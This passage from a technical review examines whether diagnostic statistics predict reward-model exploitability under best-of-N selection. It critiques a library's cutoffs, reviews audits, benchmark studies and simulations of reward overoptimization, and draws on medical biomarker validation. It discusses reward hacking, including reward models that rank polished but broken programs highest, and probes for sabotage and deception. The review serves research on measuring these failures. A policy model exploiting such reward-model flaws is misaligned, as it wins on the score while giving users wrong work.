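The 30-point effect is suspicious too. The average gap between better and worse responses in the helpfulness set was 6.4 points, so a swap that moves the score by 30 has probably put the model in a state it would never reach on real text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common kinds of intervention produce such states. It also includes constructed examples in which the altered state activates a hidden pathway but still produces the behaviour the researcher predicted, so the experiment appears to confirm a wrong explanation.

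The comparison shows that a large contribution doesn't prove a cause. A developer who finds that one layer contributes most of the score for flattery can't conclude that editing this layer would remove the bias. But the comparison doesn't show that attribution fails on reward models in general, because it uses only one pair per dimension and the patching may be flawed. The p-values, the lowest of which is 0.0002, don't indicate whether the result would hold for other examples, because the sample consists of 64 components on one example.

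### The default cutoffs

Several of the library's functions turn their statistics into labels or warnings:

| Statistic | Default cutoff | Label or warning | Support in Nadaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between two reward terms | above 0.5; below 0.2 in size; below −0.3 | "aligned"; "orthogonal"; "in-conflict" | No test. Every cosine in both models was at least 0.341, so the last two labels never occurred |
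| Distance of a patched activation from normal ones | above 2 | "divergent" | No test |
| Reliability of a patching run | below 0.7 | warning | No test |
| Correlation between two kinds of misalignment | above 0.5 in size | "correlated" | No test, and a warning that the default samples are too small |

The paper cites theoretical or empirical work behind each function, but it doesn't derive any of these cutoffs from that work or check any of them against reward models with known flaws. As of 23 June 2026, the package page still listed version 1.0.0, the version the paper describes, so no later release had revised the cutoffs.

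Changing the cosine cutoffs of 0.5 and −0.3 may have no effect. Values between the stated ranges get their label from their sign, so 0.25 presumably counts as aligned and −0.25 as in conflict. The real boundaries would then be 0.2 and −0.2.

The distance cutoff seems to come from a rule meant for single numbers. The library uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the average, adjusted for how much the data vary in each direction. For one normally distributed number, about 5% of ordinary values lie more than 2 standard deviations from the mean, but in 10 dimensions, about 95% of ordinary values have a distance above 2. The vectors in both models have 4,096 dimensions, where a typical distance is 64, so the formula, taken literally, would flag every activation.

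The reliability score has the same problem. A flagged patch counts as "harmless" if it moves the reward score by less than 10% of the original gap between the two responses, and as "pernicious" otherwise. Reliability is 1 minus the share of pernicious patches. If the library flags every patch, reliability depends only on how many components have a sizeable effect, and the warning appears once 20 of the 64 do. Grant and colleagues, who proposed the distinction between harmless and pernicious divergence, judge harm by what the researcher is claiming rather than by the size of the effect. A patch with no visible effect on the tested behaviour may still change behaviour that nobody tested.

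The correlation cutoff feeds into the cascade score, which is supposed to show whether six kinds of misalignment, such as sabotage and deception, go together:

$$\text{score} = 0.4\,\min\!\left(1, \tfrac{m}{0.2}\right) + 0.3\,|\bar r| + 0.3\,f$$

Here m is the model's average preference for misaligned responses, r̄ is the average correlation between kinds of misalignment, and f is the share of correlations that pass the cutoff. With two probes per kind, every correlation is exactly 1 or −1. With three probes per kind, unrelated scores pass the cutoff two-thirds of the time if they are normally distributed. The pairing of probes is also arbitrary, because the sabotage and deception probes use different prompts. With two probes of each, reversing the order of one set turns a correlation of 1 into −1.

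Skywork's cascade score was 1.00 and ArmoRM's was 0.60. The formula gives exactly 0.60 when both correlation terms are at their maximum and the model has no preference for misaligned responses. Nadaf warns against relying on the absolute values but suggests that the ordering of the two models may hold in a larger sample. That ordering could just reflect the units of m, which appears to be measured in raw points. Skywork's score gaps are roughly 100 times as large as ArmoRM's, so its m reaches 0.2 far more easily.

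### What the distortion index leaves out

The distortion index aims to predict which aspects of quality a policy will neglect during training. The library rescales the score gaps on all the probes so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. It then combines the rescaled values c for each aspect of quality q into a coverage C, and compares this with the best-covered aspect:

$$C(q) = 1 - \prod_i (1 - c_i), \qquad D(q) = 1 - \frac{C(q)}{\max C}$$

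Suppose helpfulness, safety and correctness have one probe each, and a reward model's score gaps on them are 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2. Their distortions are 1, 0.5 and 0. A second reward model with gaps of 0.1, 5.0 and 9.9 gets the same distortions, although it nearly ignores helpfulness and the first treats the three aspects almost equally. An aspect with no probes always gets a distortion of 1. In the documentation's example, the index flags honesty because the user supplied no honesty probes, so the flag gives no information about the reward model.

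A related function increases the distortion for policies that use tools. With ten tools, it multiplies the distortion by about 6.6, so any distortion above roughly 0.15 is capped at 1. Nadaf describes this multiplier as a heuristic.

The index takes its name from Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, who define it quite differently. For them, the distortion of a quality dimension is the weight that guides the policy's behaviour divided by the weight that people want it to have:

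$$D_i = \lambda\,\frac{r_i}{w_i} + (1 - \lambda)$$

In Wang and Huang's D_i, r_i is the weight the reward model gives dimension i, w_i is the weight people want it to have, and λ is the extent to which evaluation drives the policy's behaviour. If the evaluation misses a dimension entirely, r_i is zero and D_i takes its lowest possible value, whereas the reward-lens library gives the same dimension the highest value. More importantly, Wang and Huang's measure requires an independent estimate of what people want, which they suggest getting from experts or user studies. The library's version has no such input.

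Nadaf proposes a sensible test of the index but hasn't run it. It would involve leaving one aspect of quality out of a reward model's training, computing the index, training a policy against the reward model, and checking whether the predicted aspect gets worse.

### Testing the instrument before the model

Problems other than small samples can also produce misleading numbers. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measurement failures from research on how language models refuse requests. In each case the instrument returned a plausible number instead of an error.

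Reblitz-Richardson tested whether a direction inside the model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct belonged to a three-dimensional subspace that represents moral content. The statistic was the fraction of the direction's length that lay within the subspace. The positive control was a set of known moral directions that had not been used to construct the subspace and should have scored high. At the token where the model decides whether to refuse, they scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557), so a low score there couldn't show that a direction was unrelated to morality. Activations at that token vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, so almost any direction overlaps considerably with any three-dimensional subspace.

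The random baseline can fail as well. A single coordinate accounts for 59% of the activation variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random directions that match this pattern nearly all point along the same line. The 95th percentile of the cosine between two of them was 0.995 for Qwen and 0.90 for Llama, compared with 0.26 for OLMo.

These figures are relevant to the reward-lens cutoff of 0.5 for "aligned" reward terms. Skywork is built on Llama 3.1, and the cosines between its quality dimensions ranged from 0.534 to 0.917. The baseline of 0.90 may not apply to it, since that baseline comes from a different version of the model and probably from a different layer. But the same cosine can clearly be remarkable in one model and ordinary in another, so a single cutoff makes little sense without a baseline for each model. The choice of baseline can also be disputed. Rescaling every coordinate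 usually helped, but in one comparison it put the refusal direction above the controls, while removing the dominant coordinates put it below them.

Another check failed because it had no upper limit. On OLMo, the components' contributions should have added up to the model's actual output, giving a ratio of 1, but the ratio was 3.05. This passed the automatic check, which accepted anything above 0.90. The calculation had skipped a normalization step, and including it brought the ratio to 0.9999. The check now requires a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10.

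Reward-lens might benefit from the same check. Nadaf writes that the library omits the final normalization step from its projections, but also that the contributions add up to the model's score to floating-point precision. It's hard to see how both can be true, because normalization rescales different responses by different factors.

Reblitz-Richardson recommends comparing every measurement with a positive control and a matched random baseline, taken at the same place in the network. If an intervention gives chaotic results, the researcher should check whether it has a coherent effect on another outcome it ought to change. The researcher should also calculate the smallest detectable effect before running the experiment, and measure at a layer before the model has made its decision. For a bias probe, the controls would include some pairs where the bias is certainly present and others that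 differ only in something irrelevant, such as a person's name. If the irrelevant changes also produce a d of 2, a d of 2 for confidence is very little evidence of a confidence bias.

The evidence for these recommendations comes from one research programme, and each failure occurred on only one or two models. Reblitz-Richardson also has no estimate of how many failures the checks missed. One check, based on the number of effective dimensions, can raise false alarms. On GPT-OSS-20B, it would have rejected a position where the positive control worked.

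### How often would another analyst disagree?

Even a working diagnostic leaves the analyst with choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such choices matter for circuits, which are sets of connections inside a model that supposedly explain a behaviour. The study tested GPT-2, a small language model, on a standard task in which the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. Mahale preregistered a plan that varied seven choices, such as the method for finding the circuit and the metric for judging it, and took every option from published software.

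Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour comes from and how widely it is spread. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, given by 41% of the analyses, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common, given by 28%, placed it in the late layers.

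Part of this disagreement is about size, because some settings select 10 connections and others 10,000. When size was held fixed and the statement covered only location, two analyses still disagreed 27.1% of the time. Standardizing the most influential choice, the metric, lowered the original rate only to 59.4%. At a fixed size, the circuits disagreed less often than random circuits did (27% against 42%, when the statement included size), so they do contain some information.

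Mahale studied one small model and one task, so the percentages can't be applied to reward models. But users of reward-lens face similar choices: which example texts define a concept, which layer to read, which way round to patch, and what to use as ArmoRM's reward direction. Mahale proposes calling a claim reliable only if a large share of the defensible analyses agree on it, and the most lenient standard in the study is 80%. A developer could test a label such as "in-conflict" this way by repeating the analysis under each reasonable setting and reporting how often the label stays the same.

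### Hypothesis tests in place of a bare cutoff

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) deals with the sampling problem much better. It tests whether a superficial change makes a reward model less confident in the better of two responses. Confidence is the probability, implied by the score gap, that the model prefers the better response. Of the ten kinds of change tested, five affect the prompt, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five affect the responses, such as synonyms, Markdown formatting or translation.

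For each pair, the researchers subtract the confidence after the change from the confidence before it. If the change has no effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flips the signs at random many times. If k of B random flips produce data at least as extreme as the real data, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). The test doesn't require the differences to be normally distributed, which is useful because the researchers found that they often weren't.

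This test would show that the reward-lens probes are too small. Two pairs allow only four combinations of signs, so the p-value could hardly fall below 1/4 however large d was. Getting below 0.05 requires at least five pairs.

Even if none of the ten changes had any effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Zang and colleagues therefore control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values and applies the strictest limit to the smallest one. Zang and colleagues' version also relaxes the limits for groups of changes in which real effects seem more common.

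A reward model fails the audit for a given change if the p-value is low enough and the effect size, a paired Cohen's d, exceeds a tolerance m. The second condition prevents a model from failing over a trivial effect just because the sample is very large. But m is itself a cutoff that the auditor has to choose. The paper is also inconsistent about the units of m. Its definition of a suitable reward model treats m as a loss of confidence, while its decision rule compares m with d.

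The researchers audited 26 reward models. On chat prompts, 22 of them lost a statistically significant amount of confidence for at least one change. The largest of the 260 effect sizes was 0.906. Five of the eight finite values from reward-lens have an absolute value above 1, probably in large part because its samples are tiny, though the two tools also measure different things.

A statistically significant result in this audit is not evidence of exploitability under best-of-N. Suppose a change reduces the reward gap between a good and a bad response from 3 points to 2. The model's confidence that the good response is better falls from 95% to 88%. That drop could easily be significant over many pairs, but best-of-N still picks the good response.

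The audit also uses benchmark responses that the researchers altered, so it doesn't measure how often a particular policy would produce such responses or whether they would rank at the top. ArmoRM had highly significant losses of confidence when the responses used synonyms (d = 0.350) or another language (d = 0.500), yet it had no supported loss in the best-of-N tests by Gui and colleagues. The weakness with translation is unlikely to matter for a policy that answers English questions in English.

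The opposite error is also possible. A reward model that consistently gives its highest scores to programs with the same subtle bug could keep its confidence through all ten changes, because none of them tests whether a program works.

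## Do diagnostic values predict losses under best-of-N?

To test whether a statistic predicts losses, one can compute it for many reward models, measure V(N) for the same models, and see whether the two agree. Gui and colleagues did this with simulated reward models, where they knew the truth exactly, and then with real ones.

### Simulated reward models

The researchers combined three distributions of true utility, nine kinds of error and six correlations between score and true utility, from 0.5 to 0.95. This gave 162 simulated reward models, each tested on 20,000 pools of 512 responses. They counted a decline only if the 95% interval for the drop from the peak to N = 512, adjusted for having picked the peak from the data, lay above zero. By this standard, V(N) declined for 69 of the 162.

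In the main set, the shape of the error determined whether V(N) declined, while the correlation affected when the decline came and how large it was. With very heavy-tailed error (Student-t with 2.5 degrees of freedom), V(N) declined even at a correlation of 0.95. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the drop from 0.495 to 0.296, on a scale where true utility has a standard deviation of 1. With Gaussian error, V(N) never declined, even at a correlation of 0.5.

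Twelve more simulations used Gaussian error whose spread depended on true utility. V(N) declined in four of the six simulations where worse responses had larger errors. One of these four reward models gave the better of two responses the higher score 82.8% of the time (a rank accuracy of 0.828), but its V(N) still peaked at N = 32 and then fell by 0.6 standard deviations.

In one of the other six simulations, better responses had the larger errors, which makes it the mirror image of this case. Reversing the signs of both score and true utility turns one reward model into the other without changing rank accuracy or correlation. The mirror-image model must therefore also rank about 82.8% of pairs correctly, so any cutoff on rank accuracy classifies both models the same way. Yet the mirror-image model's V(N) was highest at N = 512, the largest budget tested.

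### One reward model, four input formats

When the Tulu-3 8B reward model received mathematics answers without the questions, the loss could have come from the missing questions or from a change in chat format. Removing the question made the answer appear as a user's message. Gui and colleagues separated the two changes by keeping the normal format and replacing the question with either the text "[Question omitted]" or a question from a different problem. Tulu scored the same pool of answers each time.

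| Input to Tulu | Rank accuracy | Excess accuracy of top 1% (points) | Peak N | Drop by N = 256 (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only, as a user's message | 58.1% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Question omitted, normal format | 69.8% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Wrong question, normal format | 61.3% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |

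Missing information can't explain the loss by itself, since omitting the question in the normal format produced no drop that the data supported. The unusual chat format is the likelier cause. A developer who ran a reward model through a slightly wrong template could mistake the template's effect on the result for a property of the model.

The excess accuracy of the top 1% is negative only in the row with the supported loss. This is weak evidence that the diagnostic predicts losses, because the researchers computed both numbers from the same labels on the same answers. The top 1% of 256 answers is two or three answers, and V(256) is the accuracy of the highest-scored one, so the two numbers could hardly differ much.

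Rank accuracy is also lowest in that row, but a cutoff drawn from this table wouldn't transfer well. On GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems, Tulu's rank accuracy with answers alone was even lower, at 56.9%, but the drop was only 0.2 points (−1.1 to 1.4).

### Six bad tails on one benchmark

The 65 combinations of reward model and task use responses from a public dataset, Preference Proxy Evaluations, which Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) released with *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. It contains 32 responses per prompt from each of four policies, with correctness checked automatically. Gui and colleagues computed the tail excess from the four highest-scored responses to each prompt. It was negative in six combinations, all on the programming benchmark MBPP+:

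| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Tail excess (points) | Peak N | Drop by N = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |

Four of the six reward models ranked pairs of programs correctly less than half the time, so an ordinary accuracy test on this benchmark would have shown that they were poor. They differ from the simulated reward model, which had 82.8% rank accuracy and a hidden defect at the very top of its ranking.

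A more negative tail excess didn't always come with stronger evidence of a loss. After correction for testing many combinations, choosing a smaller N gave a supported gain for Eurus, Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron, but not for Skywork-Llama or InternLM2-1.8B, although both had a more negative tail excess than Eurus. If the tail is defined as the top eight responses instead of the top four, Eurus's tail excess becomes +0.3 points, and a cutoff at zero would miss Eurus.

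Each of the six values is an average over four policies whose individual values differ in sign. Frick and colleagues also discarded most prompts that a policy answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, because selecting with a reward model makes little difference on them. The losses would probably be smaller on an unfiltered set.

NaiveVerbosityModel, a deliberately crude scoring rule, served as a positive control. Its tail excess was negative on all five tasks, and a smaller N gave a supported gain on three of them. The positive results for most real reward models therefore don't come from a test that can't detect failure.

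### Tail excess against ordinary rank accuracy

To test whether the diagnostics predict losses, Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each combination into two halves. They computed the diagnostics and chose the best N on one half, then measured how much that N gained over N = 32 on the other. They repeated this with the halves swapped, giving 130 tests. The 95% interval for the gain was above zero in nine tests, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

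| Predictor | Needs labels? | ROC AUC (95% interval) | Average precision (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low tail excess | yes | 0.983 (0.954 to 0.998) | 0.825 (0.449 to 0.973) |
| Low rank accuracy | yes | 0.972 (0.927 to 0.995) | 0.747 (0.337 to 0.953) |
| Spread of the top scores | no | 0.355 (0.133 to 0.589) | 0.057 (0.026 to 0.117) |
| Guessing | no | 0.5 | 0.069 |

ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen test with a loss has a higher risk value than a randomly chosen test without one. The nine tests with losses and 121 without make 1,089 such pairs. About 19 of these pairs are in the wrong order when ranked by tail excess, and about 30 when ranked by rank accuracy.

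Average precision is calculated from a list of the tests sorted from highest to lowest risk. For each loss, it takes the share of tests from the top of the list through that loss that were losses, then averages these shares. Because losses are rare, a few false alarms near the top of the list lower average precision far more than they lower ROC AUC.

Tail excess did slightly better than ordinary ranking quality, by 0.012 in AUC (interval −0.003 to 0.042) and 0.079 in average precision (−0.015 to 0.215). Both intervals include zero, so the data don't show that tail excess is the better predictor. Gui and colleagues accept this and reject any claim that ordinary ranking quality can't predict the problem. Neither predictor did well at predicting the size of the gain, with rank correlations of 0.254 and 0.258.

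The intervals are probably too narrow, because they come from resampling combinations of reward model and task as if these were independent, when the 13 reward models on MBPP+ all scored the same programs. Nearly all the losses are on MBPP+, so a diagnostic can predict many of them just by distinguishing that benchmark from the others. A rule that flagged every MBPP+ test and nothing else would catch eight of the nine losses and raise 18 false alarms, for an AUC of 0.87. Its average precision would be only about 0.28, so both labelled diagnostics contain more information than the name of the benchmark.

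The protocol may also favour tail excess. It keeps N = 32 whenever the tail excess on the first half of the prompts is not negative, which makes the gain exactly zero. If the researchers used this rule when deciding which tests counted as losses, only tests with a negative tail excess could count. Tail excess would then almost certainly get a high AUC, and the narrow gap between it and rank accuracy would be even weaker evidence in its favour.

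There is still some reason to prefer tail excess to rank accuracy. A cutoff of 54% on rank accuracy would have caught all six bad tails, but it would also have flagged Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on GPQA, where the model ranked only 53% of pairs correctly in Frick and colleagues' accuracy test but had no negative tail excess. Rank accuracy could also stop predicting losses on a new set of reward models whose errors are distributed differently, whereas the best-of-N formula would still tie tail excess to V(N).

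The spread of the top scores had an AUC below 0.5, with an interval that includes 0.5, so it gave no usable warning of losses. The theory predicts this, because the same scores can occur whether the top answers are good or bad. This result matters most for tools that work without labels.

The exercise is also a fairly easy test of prediction, because the second half of the prompts came from the same task and involved the same policies and reward model. The result shows that a loss found on some prompts tends to recur on similar ones. A developer with a new reward model or policy needs stronger evidence.

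### Benchmark scores and later performance

Benchmarks are the most widely used diagnostics for reward models, and several studies have asked whether their scores predict anything.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the true standard for the other nine, giving 90 pairs. The outcome was how much of the attainable improvement a policy achieved when the researchers optimized it against the wrong reward model:

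$$\text{ratio} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

J is the average score under the true standard, π₀ the original policy, π the policy optimized against the proxy, and π* the policy optimized against the true standard. A ratio of 1 means the proxy did no harm, and a negative ratio means optimization made the policy worse.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, used 14 public reward models to compare 16 ways to build a mathematics benchmark. They checked each design against a measure they call the degree of overoptimization, γ. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and collected 12,190 votes from human users on the resulting models. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues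 measured best-of-16 performance on seven tasks, with all responses from one policy.

| Study | Reward models | Outcome | Association with benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Share of attainable gain | Rank correlation 0.75 for best-of-N, 0.61 for PPO |
| Kim and colleagues | 14 | γ under best-of-N | r² from 0.03 to 0.94, depending on benchmark design |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | User votes after DPO | Correlation 0.77 |
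| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Average best-of-16 result | Correlation 0.87 |

(The range for Kim and colleagues is for one of two policies, with correctness as the true standard.)

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of reward models. Malik and colleagues included models with a wide range of benchmark scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get. If the relationship is linear with constant noise, a correlation of 0.87 would fall to about 0.66 among models whose scores vary half as much, and to about 0.40 among those that vary a quarter as much. Frick and colleagues deliberately chose nine popular models that scored well on the original RewardBench, and among these, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the users' votes.

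A sample of nine is also small, so the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 would run from about 0.22 to 0.95. That interval does not account for selection: Frick and colleagues examined 12 metrics in 12 domains and highlighted the strongest results.

How well a benchmark predicts γ also depends on the answers it compares. In the mathematics part of RewardBench, the correct answers are human solutions averaging 219 tokens, while the wrong answers come from a version of GPT-4 that tends to write much more. A reward model can therefore score well by preferring short answers. Kim and colleagues found that scores on this design explained only 3% of the variation in γ. When they used machine-written solutions for both the correct and wrong answers, and drew the wrong ones from many models, the figure rose to 82%. Comparing three correct answers with three wrong ones raised it to 94%.

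Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *RMB* that RewardBench rankings correlated poorly with best-of-5 results, while rankings on their own broader benchmark correlated positively. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that higher scores on its benchmark were associated with better best-of-N results in programming and mathematics. But when Kim and colleagues rebuilt its design for mathematics, the scores were only modestly related to γ (r² of about 0.4 for one policy and 0.3 for the other).

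In Wen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy correlated more strongly with best-of-N results when both were measured on the same kind of prompt. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompt.

Finally, the studies use different outcomes, and a reward model can do well on one and badly on another. InternLM2-7B had the largest best-of-N loss in the MBPP+ table, yet the model that Frick and colleagues trained with it came third of nine in the users' votes and clearly beat the untrained original. Kim and colleagues found a similar discrepancy between best-of-N and PPO. One benchmark design had an r² close to 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO results, where another design exceeded 0.83.

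### Predicting performance is not predicting a loss

The correlations in the table don't show whether a benchmark can detect exploitability. Suppose three reward models raise a policy's accuracy from 50% to 55%, 60% and 65% at N = 16, and a benchmark ranks them in that order. The benchmark predicts performance perfectly, but none of the models causes a loss. The correlation could be just as high if all three had peaked at N = 4 and then declined.

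The degree of overoptimization sounds closer to the target. Kim and colleagues define it from two curves fitted with the formula of Gao and colleagues, f for the true standard and g for the proxy:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here x is the square root of the KL divergence and k is its largest value in the experiment. A large γ means the curves are far apart. A reward model that assigned scores at random would get a large γ, but its V(N) would stay flat, so a large γ can mean that a reward model is either exploitable or useless.

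Wen and colleagues found that with one of their ten reward models as the true standard, true scores hardly fell as N grew, whichever proxy was used for selection, but with another as the standard, they fell for almost every proxy. Pairs of proxy and standard with similar accuracy appeared in both groups. Accuracy alone therefore couldn't predict whether best-of-N would eventually lower true scores, even among reward models that came from the same base model and differed only in the noise in their training labels.

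### Statistics from inside the reward model

None of these studies tested a statistic computed from a reward model's activations or weights. Gui and colleagues compared two predictors based on labels and one based on scores, and the benchmark studies all used scores.

Nadaf applied the reward-lens library to about 695 RewardBench preference pairs on each of two reward models. Preference pairs can show how a model arrives at its scores, but they don't measure V(N). With only two models, any statistic that differs between them will appear to predict any outcome that differs between them. Nadaf proposes testing the distortion index by training a policy against a reward model with one aspect of quality left out. This would be progress, but it would measure the behaviour of a trained policy. To support a verdict about best-of-N, the developer would have to replace the training step with selection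 at several values of N.

The closest evidence comes from Yu, Wu and Block, who improved best-of-N accuracy with an unfamiliarity penalty that uses the reward model's internal features. The penalty adjusts the scores of individual responses, and they didn't test whether an average of it separates reward models that have a loss from those that don't.

A first test would be easy to run because the Preference Proxy Evaluations responses and labels are public. It would compare an internal statistic, computed for the 13 reward models, with the 65 known outcomes. A statistic with a single value per reward model would predict these outcomes poorly, whatever it measured. Four reward models had a supported loss on MBPP+, and none of the four had a negative tail excess on the other four tasks. A tool that flagged exactly those four models would be right on one task out of five. To do better, the statistic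 would have to use activations on the responses for each task.

### Why not measure V(N) directly?

Tail excess and rank accuracy both need labelled responses, and anyone with labelled responses can measure V(N). This is a serious objection to using either as a diagnostic for best-of-N, and it seems decisive for tasks with automatic checks. If checking a program's correctness takes a few seconds of computing time, the developer should label the whole pool and plot V(N).

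Direct measurement can need fewer labels than the tail excess, because the developer only has to label the selected responses. Comparing N = 1, 4 and 32 takes at most three labels per prompt, or 1,500 for 500 prompts. The tail excess in Gui and colleagues' form takes at least five per prompt, four for the top responses and at least one more to estimate the average. Three labels per prompt give a noisy answer, though. With 500 prompts and about half the responses correct, the margin of error for a difference could be as large as 6 points, which is small enough to detect Starling-7B's loss on MBPP+ but probably not Eurus's.

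A diagnostic is more useful when good labels are scarce. If a doctor needs half an hour to judge one answer, 1,500 labels would take 750 hours. A label-free statistic that developers had already tested on similar reward models could save most of that time. This is still unproven, since the one label-free statistic that Gui and colleagues tested did no better than guessing.

The case for using diagnostic values is stronger in early screening. A team may train dozens of reward models and use each with several policies, and Zhou and colleagues point out that direct evaluation must be repeated whenever either changes. Kim and colleagues needed more than 500,000 responses to measure γ for a single reward model. RewardBench 2 supplies responses for its 1,865 prompts, so each new reward model only has to score them. A low score is a good reason to test a model first, but the simulated reward model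 with 82.8% rank accuracy shows why high-scoring models still need direct testing.

Diagnostics may be most valuable after a loss is found, because V(N) doesn't show the cause. For Tulu, changing the input format provided the explanation. For the six reward models with bad tails on MBPP+, Gui and colleagues compared the highest-scored wrong programs with other wrong programs. The high scorers looked polished. They were about 13% longer and more likely to parse, to include a docstring (a short description of the function) and to come with an explanation outside the code, but less likely to contain examples or tests.

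These are only correlations, but inspecting the reward model's internals might suggest which feature affects the score. A developer who suspects the docstrings could delete them from every program, score the pool again and recompute V(N). Deleting a docstring almost never changes whether a program works, so the old labels would still be valid.

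## What does medicine require before a biomarker cutoff guides decisions?

Doctors often want to know something they can't observe directly or soon enough, such as whether a cancer will return. They rely on biomarkers, measured characteristics that indicate what is happening in the body, such as the level of a protein in the blood. A reward model's diagnostic statistic similarly stands in for a loss that takes labelled responses to measure. Many biomarkers have failed as substitutes, and medical researchers have worked out in some detail what a cutoff needs before anyone acts on it.

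### Three kinds of validation

The glossary in the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), from the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and National Institutes of Health, defines analytical validation as establishing that a test measures accurately and consistently when people follow a stated procedure. Clinical validation establishes that the result identifies or predicts the condition of interest. Clinical utility is the conclusion that using the test improves health overall or provides useful information for diagnosis, treatment or prevention.

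A test called Tissue of Origin illustrates the difference. It uses the activity of about 2,000 genes to identify the organ where a tumour started. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), a US report on tests that combine many molecular measurements, results from three laboratories agreed 89.3% of the time, which is analytical evidence. The test matched the recorded diagnosis for 88.5% of 462 specimens, which is evidence of clinical validity. Neither number measures whether patients do better when their doctors order the test.

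*Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li et al., 2025) cites software that helps doctors spot polyps in the bowel. Its developers had validated it on improved detection, but in a randomized trial in community practice, doctors using it found no more of the clinically relevant growths. Their procedures also took longer and turned up more irrelevant findings.

The glossary defines a test as the materials, the measuring procedure and the criteria for interpreting the measurement, so a new cutoff makes a new test even if the measurement stays the same. The cutoff also determines how precise the measurement has to be. Suppose the cutoff is 0.5 and repeated measurements of the same reward model have a standard deviation of 0.1. A model whose true value is 0.55 would fall on the wrong side of the cutoff 31% of the time, while one at 0.9 almost never would. *Biomarker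 Qualification* (2018), the FDA's draft guidance on biomarkers for drug trials, asks developers to define cutoffs before they complete analytical validation, probably in part for this reason.

Analytical validation also covers how people handle the sample. AlloMap is a blood test for early signs that a patient is rejecting a transplanted heart. Its developers found 68 genes whose activity tracked rejection, but dropped six because their readings depended on how long the blood took to process. For a reward-model statistic, the chat template needs a similar check, because a change of template was the most likely cause of Tulu's loss on mathematics problems.

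### A cutoff is valid for a stated use

Medical regulators validate a biomarker only for a particular context of use, meaning a stated population, purpose and decision. The FDA asks developers to state what type of biomarker it is, what they will use it for, at what stage, and in which patients or laboratory models.

The purpose matters because a test that answers one question may not answer a similar one. MammaPrint is a 70-gene test for the risk that a breast cancer will spread. The FDA cleared it for doctors to use as a sign of prognosis, alongside other information, but not to predict response to therapy or help select it. A patient at high risk may still gain nothing from a particular drug. Likewise, a statistic that predicts a loss under best-of-32 might not help predict whether reinforcement learning against the same reward model will go wrong, or whether retraining would help.

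A positive result can mean different things in different populations. The Institute of Medicine reports that 52% of the women whom MammaPrint had classed as having a poor prognosis in earlier work developed distant metastases. In a group of 100 mostly postmenopausal women, the figure was 12%. Developers sometimes respond by setting a separate cutoff for each population. OVA1, a blood test that helps assess pelvic masses for ovarian cancer, gives a score from 0 to 10. After discussions with the FDA, its makers set the cutoff at 5.0 for premenopausal women and 4.4 for postmenopausal women.

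How much evidence a biomarker needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. The FDA gives the example of a biomarker for early drug toxicity, where a missed case may harm patients in a trial and a false alarm may end the development of a good drug. Using the biomarker alongside existing safety checks lowers both risks, so the FDA would accept weaker evidence for that use. The FDA also suggests starting with a narrow use and expanding it as data accumulate.

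A team could follow the same path with a reward-model diagnostic. It would need little evidence to use the statistic to decide which of 30 reward models to test first, because a mistake would only delay a test, but it would need much more evidence to use the statistic to skip direct testing.

The FDA's biomarker guidance sets no minimum accuracy. FDA staff issued it for comment in December 2018, and it was still a draft in August 2026. It covers drug development, and a biomarker qualified for that use doesn't automatically qualify for routine care.

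### Five phases

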